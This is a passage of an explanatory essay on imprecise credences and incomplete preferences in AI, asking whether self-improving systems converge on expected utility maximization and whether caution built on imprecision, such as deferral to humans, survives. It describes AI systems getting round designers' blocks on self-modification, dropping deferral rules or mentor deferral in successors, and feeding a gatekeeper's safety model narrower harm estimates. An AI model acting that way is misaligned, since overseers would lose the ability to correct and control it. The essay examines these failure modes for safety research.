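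Infra-Bayesians can represent some predictors as ordinary environments that don't react to the policy. They include a separate environment for each possible prediction, and stipulate that the agent gets an extremely high reward if it proves the prediction wrong. An agent that considers only the worst case then acts as if the prediction were always right. This works for Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice always shows whether the prediction was wrong. It can fail for Parfit's hitchhiker, because a hitchhiker whom the driver wrongly distrusts stays in the desert and never gets the chance to pay. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) states a theorem relating the best policies for the original problem and for its representation, under a condition called pseudocausality that excludes such cases. A precise agent couldn't safely use the same representation, because it would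 give some probability to the environments where the prediction is wrong, and the high reward would tempt it to act unpredictably.

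## Whether self-improving AI systems would converge on expected utility

Infra-Bayesian agents have no reason to rewrite themselves in the ticket example because their update rule already preserves their plan. An older argument in AI safety predicts that most capable AI systems would rewrite themselves, and that they would all end up maximizing expected utility. If so, an AI system that started with imprecise credences wouldn't keep them for long. The argument has four premises:

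1. A capable system notices when its way of choosing leads to losses that it could have avoided.
2. It can change its way of choosing.
3. It prefers changes that remove such losses, as long as they don't cost too much.
4. Only maximizing expected utility removes all of them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, gives an early version of the argument for convergence. Omohundro's example of an avoidable loss is a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps paying to travel in a circle. Competitors have an incentive to find weaknesses like this, but they create pressure to fix only the ones they are currently exploiting. A self-improving system would look for every weakness it might have and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro concludes that the limit of this process is an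 agent with one utility function and one probability distribution, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

Omohundro also doubts that designers could block the process. A system averse to changing its own code might build other agents to do the forbidden computations, or run a second program on top of itself and change that program instead.

Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, is more cautious. If a human can easily work out that a system will waste resources in some way, strong and general optimization should already have removed the problem. So we shouldn't expect to predict any particular violation of coherence, though the system may still have some that are hard to find. Yudkowsky also allows that someone might make a system powerful by brute force and prevent it from improving itself. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*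 (2017) appeals informally to the complete class theorem, which was used earlier to show that maximality usually permits only policies that are optimal under some prior.

The first two premises seem plausible for very capable systems. An imprecise agent can see that refusing both of Elga's bets is worse than taking both, and a system that can edit its own code could change itself to avoid refusing both. The other two premises are more doubtful, especially the fourth.

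### What the theorems establish

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the fourth premise. People often support that premise by citing John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions: Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options to the other or to be exactly indifferent between them. Gamma-maximin violates Independence. The theorem isn't about losses, so it can't show that an agent which violates a condition will suffer any.

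Other theorems do concern losses. The Dutch book theorems show that an agent whose credences violate the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But they restrict credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than other policies, but Thornley objects that it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

Some commenters replied that the post's title is wrong, because the theorems connect avoiding certain kinds of loss with certain kinds of coherence. One added that Thornley needed a better argument against Completeness. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a coherence theorem. Under either definition, we need further assumptions to conclude that an agent that avoids sure losses has a single prior.

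Thornley's criticism helps some imprecise agents more than others. Thornley notes that the leading sure-loss arguments for Independence assume Completeness. Agents that use E-admissibility or maximality violate Completeness, because these rules leave options incomparable. Gamma-maximin satisfies Completeness by giving every option a score, so an agent that follows it can't escape those arguments on these grounds. It also has trouble with sequences of choices. In the earlier rain example, it took 0.05 and left because it knew it wouldn't carry out a plan worth 0.1.

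The objection to the complete class theorem also depends on why the preferences are incomplete. The theorem assumes that each policy has a definite payoff in each state of the world. An agent that can't compare two prizes may be unable to assign these payoffs. The rain agent can assign them, because it knows exactly what every ticket is worth in rain and in dry weather and is unsure only about which will occur. The theorem therefore applies to it, and under the usual conditions any policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected payoff under some prior.

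The fourth premise is then true of the rain agent in one sense and false in another. To remove every avoidable loss, the agent has to choose a policy that some expected utility maximizer would choose. But it can do that by writing down a threshold while keeping its whole credal set.

### A rule about rejected options

Thornley also proposes a way for agents with incomplete preferences to avoid losses over a sequence of choices. Suppose the rain agent's credences run from 0.3 to 0.7, and it holds a ticket on rain and 0.05 in cash. Someone offers to swap both for a ticket against rain. If the agent accepts, it will then be offered a swap back to a ticket on rain, but without the cash.

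| Final holding | Expected utility | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain and 0.05 | p + 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Ticket against rain | 1 − p | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ticket on rain | p | 0.30 | 0.70 |

E-admissibility and maximality permit each swap, but an agent that makes both has given away 0.05. Thornley's rule is that an agent should not choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. By making the first swap, the agent turns down the ticket on rain with the cash. The same ticket without the cash is worse under every member of its credal set, so the agent keeps the ticket against rain. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it finds the ticket against rain and the ticket on rain without the cash incomparable. The agent also remains free to make or refuse the first swap.

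The rule never requires an agent to choose something it likes less than another available option, provided that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it knows which offers are coming and can predict its own choices. Thornley's proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z.
2. Suppose the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to the remaining option, Z.
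3. Then Z is worse than Y, which is worse than X, so Z is also worse than X.
4. The agent could have foreseen that turning down X would lead only to something worse, so it would not have turned X down.

The rule also keeps an agent from refusing both of Elga's bets. An agent that refuses bet A has turned down the chance to take both bets for a sure $5. Refusing B as well would leave it with nothing, so it takes B. The agent uses its memory only to choose among options that E-admissibility and maximality permit, as a resolute agent uses its plan.

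*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not previously worse than another of them. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss that they merely permit. E-admissibility and maximality already meet the first requirement in Elga's case, and the new rule is meant to meet the second.

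Petersen shows that naive agents that use the rule are invulnerable if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. Sophisticated agents are invulnerable even when it does, as in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Resolute agents are the easiest case because they never abandon the plan they judged acceptable at the start.

These results model an agent as a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function. This framework allows imprecise credences, but Petersen assumes precise ones for simplicity. With imprecise credences, a rule about rejected options isn't always enough. If a coin toss determines which ticket the rain agent can buy at 0.4, the agent hasn't turned anything down before the offer, so it may refuse either ticket. Only an agent that remembers what it had planned to do if offered the other ticket avoids the policy of refusing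 whichever ticket it is offered.

### The incentive to fill gaps in advance

If remembering past choices or following a plan can prevent losses, it is less clear why an agent would change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it would have an incentive to do so. They imagine sharing a pizza, where each of them can veto trading it for another pizza.

| Value to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
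|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, though both prefer pepperoni. They do better if each agrees in advance to give up his veto. If the two kinds of trade happen equally often, they have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

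If one kind of exchange would happen more often than the other, the two parties can randomize the agreement. Suppose that without vetoes there would be 30 exchanges of mushroom for anchovy and 60 of anchovy for pepperoni. David could agree to give up his veto with probability one half. On average there would be 30 exchanges of each kind, and both parties would gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has a reason to fill them, and that only utility maximizers have no such reason.

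The members of a credal set can be treated like John and David. Suppose the rain agent buys a ticket only if every member of its set approves. It then buys tickets on or against rain only at prices below 0.3. With an even mix of the two at random prices, that policy was worth 0.105. The member with p = 0.3 could stop vetoing tickets on rain priced between 0.3 and 0.5, and the member with p = 0.7 could do the same for tickets against rain. The agent would then buy any ticket priced below 0.5, a policy that was worth 0.125.

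An agent that vetoes every disputed purchase has a reason to change, but it only needs to adopt a price threshold. Tossing a coin to choose a precise prior of 0.3 or 0.7 wouldn't help, because that is also worth 0.105.

The bargain also requires the members to agree about which offers are coming. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that subagents with different beliefs about the offers might find no agreement that suits both. If the rain agent thinks the mix of tickets could be anything, one member of its larger credal set has p = 0.3 and assigns probability 1 to every ticket being on rain. Under that member, buying below 0.3 is already optimal, so no change improves on the present policy under every member.

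Thornley replied in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's post that a veto isn't the only way to act on incomplete preferences. An agent could instead follow what he calls the Caprice Rule. Such an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by some, then picks arbitrarily among the rest. If it has a mushroom pizza and knows it can trade that for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom. It may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni.

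Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley extends the rule to uncertain offers by treating a trade as a lottery over its possible outcomes. Suppose an agent with a mushroom pizza can trade it for anchovy. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it will be offered pepperoni, and it thinks it would accept that offer with probability r. Trading for anchovy is then a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability r/2 and anchovy with probability 1 − r/2, which the agent can compare with keeping the mushroom.

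Thornley adds that if an agent doesn't foresee a later offer, it won't regard its loss as a reason to change, because it doesn't know it could have done better. This seems right for a system that never learns what it missed, but one that reviews its record would find out. It could then prepare for similar offers by filling the gaps in its preferences, but it could also do so by improving its forecasts or making a plan.

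Wentworth's other point is harder to answer. In Thornley's examples, an agent that uses the Caprice Rule has no reason to fill its gaps, but it also has no reason to keep them. Thornley agrees that this indifference remains a problem. The rain agent is in the same position, because its rule permits it to adopt any prior from 0.3 to 0.7. Neither E-admissibility nor maximality gives an agent a reason to keep its credal set, so a small advantage of some other kind, such as saving memory, could be enough to make the agent precise.

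### Whether repeated choices make an agent precise

An agent that never changes its credal set might still come to behave like a precise one. Suppose the rain agent is offered a series of tickets on the same day's rain at different prices. If it buys k tickets, its expected gain is kp minus what it paid. For any given k, the k cheapest tickets give the largest expected gain, whatever p is. So if the agent avoids every sequence of choices that some other sequence beats for every p, it buys the cheapest tickets and refuses the rest, as a precise agent would.

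The agent may not know the prices in advance, but at each point it can compare its choices with all the others it could have made on the offers so far. After refusing a ticket at 0.4, it can't buy one at 0.5, because it could have had the same ticket for 0.1 less. If it then buys at 0.35, it also has to buy at 0.33. It now has a free choice only at prices between 0.35 and 0.4, and later choices in that range will narrow it further.

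A commenter worried that each arbitrary choice under the Caprice Rule adds a new preference. Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences would move toward completeness, but said they would become complete only after it had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

Whether one of the rain agent's choices restricts another depends on how its credal set connects the two questions. Suppose the agent refuses a ticket on Monday's rain at 0.4 and buys one on Tuesday's rain at 0.6. If every member of the set gives the two days the same chance of rain, buying only the Monday ticket would have been 0.2 better in expectation under every member. But if the chances can differ, one member may give rain a probability of 0.3 on Monday and 0.7 on Tuesday. Under that member the agent chose well, so Monday's refusal doesn't restrict what it does on Tuesday.

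Petersen calls the gradual loss of free choices "trammelling" and argues that it doesn't happen when an agent knows all the choices it will face. Suppose a mule is hungry and thirsty, can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and sets off arbitrarily toward the hay. Anyone watching can now predict where it will end up, but the mule hasn't come to prefer hay, because it is only carrying out a choice that its preferences left open.

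An agent may also discover options it hadn't considered. Petersen proves that its choices stay equally free if the new options lead only to outcomes it already knew about. If they lead to new outcomes, the agent can lose some of that freedom but never all of it. For example, suppose it can compare any two jewels and any two photograph albums, but can't compare a jewel with an album. However many offers it gets, it can still choose freely between at least one jewel and one album.

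This last result assumes that comparability is transitive, so that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. The rain agent violates this assumption. It can compare a sure 0.5 with a sure 0.2, and a sure 0.2 with a ticket on rain, which is worth at least 0.3, but it can't compare the sure 0.5 with the ticket. Petersen's guarantee therefore doesn't cover imprecise agents that may choose between bets and sure amounts. The ticket example suggests that such an agent can lose nearly all its freedom on a single question.

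Against Petersen's account, Wentworth argued that an agent which picks a plan at the start and follows it acts from then on as if its preferences were complete, so the trammelling has just happened all at once. Petersen replied that picking an option doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick a different one if it faced the same choice again. Wentworth seems right about how the agent behaves while it follows its plan, which is what matters to someone who wants to use incomplete preferences to keep an AI system safe. But Petersen's point bears more directly on whether the agent has become precise. The rain agent still has its whole range of credences when a question comes up that the plan doesn't cover.

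### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

Thornley's examples mostly concern values. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may find them incomparable, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person may know exactly what each choice will bring, whereas the rain agent knows how much it values money and is unsure only about the weather.

An agent's choices don't always reveal whether it is unsure about the world or about its own tastes. An agent that hesitates over a ticket that pays a prize if it rains might be unsure whether it will rain, or unsure how much it would enjoy the prize on a wet day. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) drops Completeness from a standard list of conditions and finds that preferences satisfying the rest can be represented by a convex set of state-dependent expected utilities, in which the value of a prize can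 vary with the state of the world. At least one member of the set must pair a probability function with a state-independent utility function, but the others needn't. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) propose separate measures for the incompleteness of beliefs and of tastes.

The convergence argument applies differently to the two kinds. The pair of swaps that leaves the rain agent 0.05 worse off would also work on the owner of the egg, and the rule about rejected options protects both. But the complete class theorem has weaker consequences for uncertain values. Suppose an agent has several scales of value and considers policies that no other policy beats on every scale in every state. If the agent can randomize, each such policy is best for some set of weights on the combinations of state and scale. Those weights could favor the egg if it rains and the album if it stays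 dry, so the policy may not match that of any agent with a single utility function for all weather.

An agent that is unsure about facts can also become more precise by learning. If the rain agent's set includes a range of possible long-run frequencies, a few thousand days of records might narrow its range for rain to a few hundredths. It would then be nearly precise about rain without having modified itself, and for a reason Levi would accept. The other agent can't learn from weather records whether to take the egg or the album. A self-improving system might therefore end up with precise credences about things it has often observed, imprecise ones where evidence is scarce, and lasting gaps in its values.

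The stakes may matter as well as the evidence. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) treats an agent's preferences as indeterminate when its confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes of the decision. The agent could then have a definite preference about a ticket that pays a dollar but be undecided about one that pays a million. Hill suggests two ways to complete such preferences, one of which is to rely only on beliefs in which the agent has enough confidence. Such an agent would already act decisively in most small decisions, where a seller could most easily repeat the same offer. Its remaining indeterminate preferences would concern rare, large decisions, so it would have less to gain by completing them in advance.

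### Costs, designers and training

Even if an agent could avoid some losses by changing itself, the change may not be worthwhile. *AI prediction case study 5* argues, against Omohundro, that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI would be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. At most, a system that isn't one will predictably lose assets in certain circumstances. If those circumstances are rare, fixing the system may take more resources than it saves. For example, company boards face strong competition but still decide by majority vote, even though a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Omohundro's claim allows for this, because he says that a system will remove its weaknesses if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

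The need to save computation could move an agent toward precise credences or away from them. If an agent has a separate range of credences for each of 20 independent propositions, it may have to check every combination of highest and lowest credences, more than a million in all, to find the lowest expected utility of a complicated option. With a single prior, it does one calculation. But maximizing expected utility exactly in a detailed model of the world is also far beyond any real computer. A real system would have to approximate, and a few plans for the most likely offers might take less computation than a full set of precise credences.

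The people who build an AI system may determine whether its preferences are complete before the system can modify itself. Wentworth and Lorell note that their argument fits best where something other than the agent, such as a designer, evolution or the training process, selects the agent's preferences for their future effects. Thornley accepts that a designer could complete an agent's preferences and that training might make this hard to avoid, but he points out that designers could also choose to leave them incomplete.

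He also questions whether a designer would always have a reason to fill them. Suppose a short-sighted agent will choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B would let it go on to get something better than A. In the other, choosing A would let it go on to get something better than B. If the agent picks A with probability r, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is one half whatever r is, so making it always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If the first situation instead has probability 0.6, always choosing B lowers the chance of a miss to 0.4, but teaching the agent to look ahead could lower it to zero.

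Training can make a system act as if it had a precise credence, even if no one exploits it. Suppose a system learns to trade tickets that pay $1 if it rains, with random prices and its earnings as the reward, and it rains on 55% of the training days. Buying earns more on average than refusing when the price is below $0.55, and less when the price is above it, so with enough training the system will buy below $0.55 and refuse above it. The training data determines a particular number, whereas the threat of sure losses rarely gives a reason to prefer one prior over another. But this pressure applies only to the kinds of decisions that come up in training. A system that has never traded on earthquakes gets no such number for them, and might respond to an earthquake ticket in any way.

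It would therefore be easy to read too much into an AI model's consistent choices. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes the objection that any sequence of behavior fits some utility function. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted a short trip. Learning anything from a model's choices requires assumptions about what it values, such as the assumption in the ticket examples that it values money.

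The format of the test matters too, because a model forced to choose between two outcomes will name one even if its preferences leave them incomparable. To detect this, researchers would have to improve one outcome slightly, as in the usual test for incomparability. Even a model that passed every such test might have learned to choose consistently in training, so its results would be weak evidence about self-modification. A more direct test would give a system real gaps in its preferences, a way to change its decision rule and advance notice of the offers it will face. Researchers could then see whether it adopts a prior, writes itself a plan or leaves its rule alone.

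## Whether caution built on imprecision would survive

Some designers want an AI system to have imprecise credences because they hope it will hold back when it can't tell whether an action is safe. Such a system could lose this caution even if it kept its credal set, and it could also stay cautious after giving up the set.

Suppose an AI system is considering an action that gains 1 if it is safe and loses 10 if it causes a catastrophe. The system can instead defer to a person, which is worth 0. If the probability of a catastrophe is p, the action's expected utility is (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, so acting is better than deferring only if p is below 1/11. The system's credences in a catastrophe run from 0.01 to 0.3, so the action's expected utility runs from −2.3 to 0.89.

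Gamma-maximin requires the system to defer, because −2.3 is less than 0. E-admissibility and maximality permit it to act or to defer. Under either of these rules, it will reliably defer only if its designers also instruct it to defer whenever the credal set doesn't settle the matter. So the caution can come from worst-case evaluation or from a deferral rule.

The system could easily lose its deferral rule. Under E-admissibility or maximality, it may adopt any prior in its set. If it adopts 0.01, it values the action at 0.89 and acts. The instruction to defer may remain in its code but has no effect, because a single prior ranks the options unless they tie exactly. To stay cautious, the system would also have to keep its old range, or write a plan with the same effect, and neither decision rule gives it a reason to do so. Molinari's result about successors with a default option helps little.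 If deferring is the default, the result gives the system a reason to prefer the designers' rule to always deferring, but no reason to prefer it to a rule that acts more often.

Worst-case caution can survive as a pessimistic prior. A system that follows Gamma-maximin still defers if it becomes precise by adopting the least favorable prior, 0.3. (For this one decision, every prior from 1/11 to 0.3 is least favorable, since the best achievable expected utility is 0 under each. If the gain varied and was sometimes above about 4.3, acting would sometimes have positive expected utility even at 0.3, and only 0.3 would be least favorable.) The system also has no need to become precise as long as a higher p makes every available action worse, because the same member of the set is then always the worst case and the system's separate choices already form the best policy.

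### When inaction is risky too

That changes if the system also faces decisions in which the danger is a reason to act. Suppose p is the probability that a power plant's control software has a flaw, and the system will face one of two decisions, each with probability one half. The first is whether to run the plant at full power, the action above. The second is whether to install a patch, which gains 10.5 if the flaw exists and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. Installing the patch has an expected value of 11p − 0.5, which could be as low as −0.39, so Gamma-maximin requires the system to defer here too.

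| Policy | Expected utility | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in whichever case comes up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only run at full power | (1 − 11p)/2 | 0.445 | −1.15 |
| Only install the patch | (11p − 0.5)/2 | −0.195 | 1.4 |
| Defer in whichever case comes up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three decision rules forbid always deferring, because acting in both cases is worth 0.25 more under every member of the set. Gamma-maximin selects acting in both cases, so a system that can bind itself will run the plant at full power if that decision comes up, even though the probability of a catastrophe could be 0.3. Adopting the least favorable prior wouldn't make the system cautious again, because that prior now lies between 1/22 and 1/11, where running at full power is worth at least as much as deferring.

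This has the same structure as the tickets on and against rain, but a designer may be less willing to accept the result. If the utilities are right, the designer has little reason to object, since the policy is better however likely the flaw is. But the designer may doubt the utilities, or doubt that the two decisions are equally likely. If the system has no idea how likely each decision is, its worst case is being asked only about full power, so it goes back to deferring.

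Deferring may also be worth more than 0. Suppose the person can tell whether the action is safe, lets the system go ahead only if it is, and causes a delay that reduces the value of deferring by c. Deferring is then worth 1 − p − c, which is 10p − c more than acting alone. If c is below 0.1, deferring has the higher expected value under every prior in the set, so a system that adopted 0.01 as its prior would still defer. If c is 0.5, that system would stop deferring, because it values acting alone at 0.89 and deferring at 0.49. Deferral is much more likely to last if the system expects to gain from it than if the system defers only because its decision rule doesn't otherwise settle what to do.

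### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that has both kinds of caution. The agent starts with a precise prior over many world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each model assigns probabilities to the agent's future observations and rewards. To choose an action, the agent takes models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

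The agent also has a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its worst case is zero.

The credal set here is drawn from one precise posterior. Suppose the posterior gives 97% to a model on which the risky action has a 0.01 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 3% to a model on which the chance is 0.3. With β at 0.95, the first model alone is enough to reach the threshold, and the agent acts. With β at 0.98, it needs both models, so its worst case is −2.3 and it defers. An ordinary Bayesian with the same posterior would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0187 and value the action at 0.79. So whether this agent would want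 to remove its pessimism depends on whether it evaluates the change by its full posterior, on which deferring forgoes an expected 0.79, or by its worst case, on which deferring avoids an expected loss of 2.3.

Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened, and covers any event that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, other than through an action the mentor chose, is at most

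(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c compares it with a pessimistic variant that has prior probability c × w. The proof goes:

1. The variant agrees with the true model until the event happens, and then gives zero reward forever.
2. Until the event happens, no evidence can favor one over the other, so the variant keeps c times the true model's probability.
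3. If that is more than 1 − β, the variant is in the agent's set. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.
4. Misleading evidence could lower the true model's probability, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. This gives the bound.

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, β has to be 0.99999 to keep the risk to 1%. Every action is unprecedented under some description, so for a given β the theorem is informative only about events for which c isn't too small. It also assumes that the world-models the agent considers include the true one, and that the agent has all the computing power it needs.

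If the agent's models of the mentor include the true one, its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero even if nobody removes the deferral. The pessimism lasts longer for actions the agent has never tried. The models in the set come to agree about the results of what the agent does, but they can still predict different results for untried actions.

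Cohen and Hutter assume a fixed agent, whose actions always come from the same formula unless the mentor chooses them. But by one of their corollaries, with the same high probability, the agent gains nothing by its worst-case standard from causing an unprecedented event. If rewriting its own code is such an event, the agent has no reason to do it. This protection ends once the event has a precedent, for example if the mentor has the agent install a routine update. An update that lowers β might still be unprecedented, but that is a more specific event, and c may be smaller for it.

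A successor might not defer to the mentor either. Cohen and Hutter added the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. The rule for deferring isn't part of what the agent maximizes, so an agent building a successor to maximize worst-case reward would have no clear reason to include it.

The trap experiments by Aryal and colleagues give some idea of what a system could lose by dropping its pessimism. When 99% of the worlds were risky, the catastrophe rate was 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent, 4% for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, and 65% for a Bayesian agent that started with a 1% credence in a risky world. A system that replaced its whole range with the prior 0.01 would be in much the same position as the last of these agents. The problems were small and had no lasting states, and the agents couldn't modify themselves.

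### Uncertainty about the goal

Imprecision can also concern what an agent should want. Suppose designers know that the utility function they gave a system is somewhat wrong, but don't know where. The system can represent this doubt with a set of utility functions. It can then judge each way of choosing by its lowest expected utility across the set. Infra-Bayesians call this kind of evaluation an infrafunction.

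For example, suppose a person would choose among four actions with equal probability. Their stated utilities are 10, 8, 2 and 0, and the errors in these utilities average at most 1 in size. The errors then total at most 4, and one action could have all of that error.

| Way of choosing | Stated expected utility | Lowest over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | 10 | 6 |
| Equal chance of the best two | 9 | 7 |
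| Equal chance of all four | 5 | 4 |

The system prefers to choose randomly between the two best actions, because a large error in either would then affect it only half the time. This is a case of quantilization, in which an agent samples from the top part of a reference distribution, such as the distribution of actions a human might take, instead of picking the best action. Designers might want this because the utility function may be wrong about an action to which it assigns extremely high utility.

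Quantilization would be unstable in an agent with a single utility function. A random choice is optimal for such an agent only if every action it might pick is optimal, so an agent programmed to choose randomly between the first two actions would have a reason to rewrite itself to always take the first. The system with the set of utility functions has no such reason, because always taking the first action would lower its worst case from 7 to 6.

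The same holds after the system learns something, if it updates its set of utility functions the way infra-Bayesians update credal sets. This means adding to each function a constant for what the system's plan would have achieved had it learned something else. If the environment is known and the plan for other histories is fixed, optimizing the updated set is at least as good, by the original standard, as optimizing any other goal. The system therefore has a reason to pass the whole set and a record of its plan to its successor.

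The stability depends on the doubt being permanent. If the system learned the average error was below 0.5, it would go back to always taking the first action. It would also see no advantage in randomizing if it thought the error could depend on the result of the draw, as with the bookie who moves after the coin lands.

### Checks outside the system

A deferral rule may be harder for a system to lose if something outside the system enforces it. Dalrymple (2024) proposed such a design in *Safeguarded AI*, for a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). People and AI systems would together write a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI controller will work. A "gatekeeper" would let the controller operate only with a machine-checked proof that it was safe enough.

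The model can be imprecise, combining ordinary probabilities with unknowns that have no probabilities. The proof has to limit the probability of harm under every plausible starting condition, rather than on average. One sample requirement is that the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

If the model gave the risky action a probability of catastrophe between 0.01 and 0.3, the action would fail this test at every probability in that range. A controller would gain nothing by adopting a much lower prior, because the gatekeeper uses the model's range, not the controller's credences.

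A proof about one neural network doesn't cover a rewritten network, so this guarantee assumes a fixed agent. But Dalrymple also describes a version that checks each action before the controller takes it. A verifier has to certify that, after the action, a simple backup controller could very likely still return the system to safety. If the verifier can't certify this in time, the backup takes over. A successor with different credences would face the same checks, as long as the verifier, the backup and the model stay in place. The model may be the weak point, because AI systems would help to write it. A system that stood to gain from an action could propose a narrower range for the probability of harm, and the humans who audit the model would have to notice the change.

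ARIA has since dropped the phase that would have developed specialized AI systems to use these tools, because it expected general-purpose models to gain many of the same abilities soon anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann's May 2026 version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now concentrates on tools for mathematical modeling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Its web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, describes £22 million of funding for eight projects on whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

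The new plan keeps limits on harm relative to doing nothing, backup controllers, and a framework for both kinds of uncertainty. But Ammann says the program hopes to work up to imprecise probabilistic models after deterministic and ordinary probabilistic ones. A proof that a program is correct for every input may need no probabilities at all, so success in the first projects would provide little evidence about whether caution based on imprecision works.

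### When every option looks terrible

Critics object that worst-case rules give useless advice when a credal set is wide enough to represent serious ignorance. Suppose the system thinks that acting could cause a catastrophe with any probability from 0 to 1, and that deferring could too. Both options have a worst case of −10, so Gamma-maximin permits either. If the catastrophe from acting were only −9.9, the rule would require the system to act. Maximality permits almost any option when the set is very wide. So extreme imprecision doesn't reliably make a system cautious, and the caution in the first example depended on assuming that deferring was safe.

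Less extreme sets can also lead to stubborn behavior. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines. Their chances of paying could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second, which guaranteed an average of 0.4, and would have continued however often the first paid more. This policy is sensible against an opponent who adjusts the machines to trick the agent, but wasteful otherwise. Cohen and Hutter mention 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

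Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that infra-Bayesian agents take the worst case only within each hypothesis, not over everything imaginable. Suppose the system gives 5% to a hypothesis on which it gets −10 whatever it does, and 95% to one on which the risky action has a probability of catastrophe between 0.01 and 0.05. The worst-case value of acting under the second hypothesis is 0.45, so acting is worth at least 0.95 × 0.45 − 0.5 overall, or about −0.07. Deferring is worth −0.5. The first hypothesis lowers both values by 0.5, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the system acts. With the original range of 0.01 to 0.3, it would still defer.

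These agents can also learn. Under Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, a wide hypothesis doesn't limit an agent's long-run average if a narrower one is also true. They measure regret against what the agent could have guaranteed, because regret measured against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

This answers the objection for repeated decisions in which the agent can recover from mistakes, but it is much weaker for catastrophes. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, each hypothesis allows the same set of results for an action in every round, whatever happened before. A hypothesis that allowed for a catastrophe ending all later reward would guarantee a reward of zero, so low regret on it would mean nothing. Cohen and Hutter note that traps like this make regret bounds impossible in general environments, so they show only that their agent eventually does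 as well as its mentor.

Cohen and Hutter also have a different reply to the charge of excessive pessimism. Their agent ignores the least probable models, so with β at 0.99 it can still exploit a pattern it is more than 99% sure of. They think humans miss such patterns very often, which would leave the agent plenty of room to outperform a human mentor. But this argument is informal, and the β of 0.99999 in the earlier example would leave less room.

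Dalrymple's requirement avoids the problem of two equally terrible options by comparing the controller with one that does nothing. A disaster that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the controller. Doing nothing always passes, but there is a danger that nothing else will. Dalrymple planned to start with problems that scientists understand well and whose outcomes don't depend too much on small details, such as balancing an electricity grid. The model can use fairly narrow ranges for these problems.

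Narrower ranges make a worst-case rule more useful, but the system is then cautious only about dangers that the ranges include. If the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.3 and the credal set stops at 0.05, the system calculates a worst-case expected value of 0.45 and acts.
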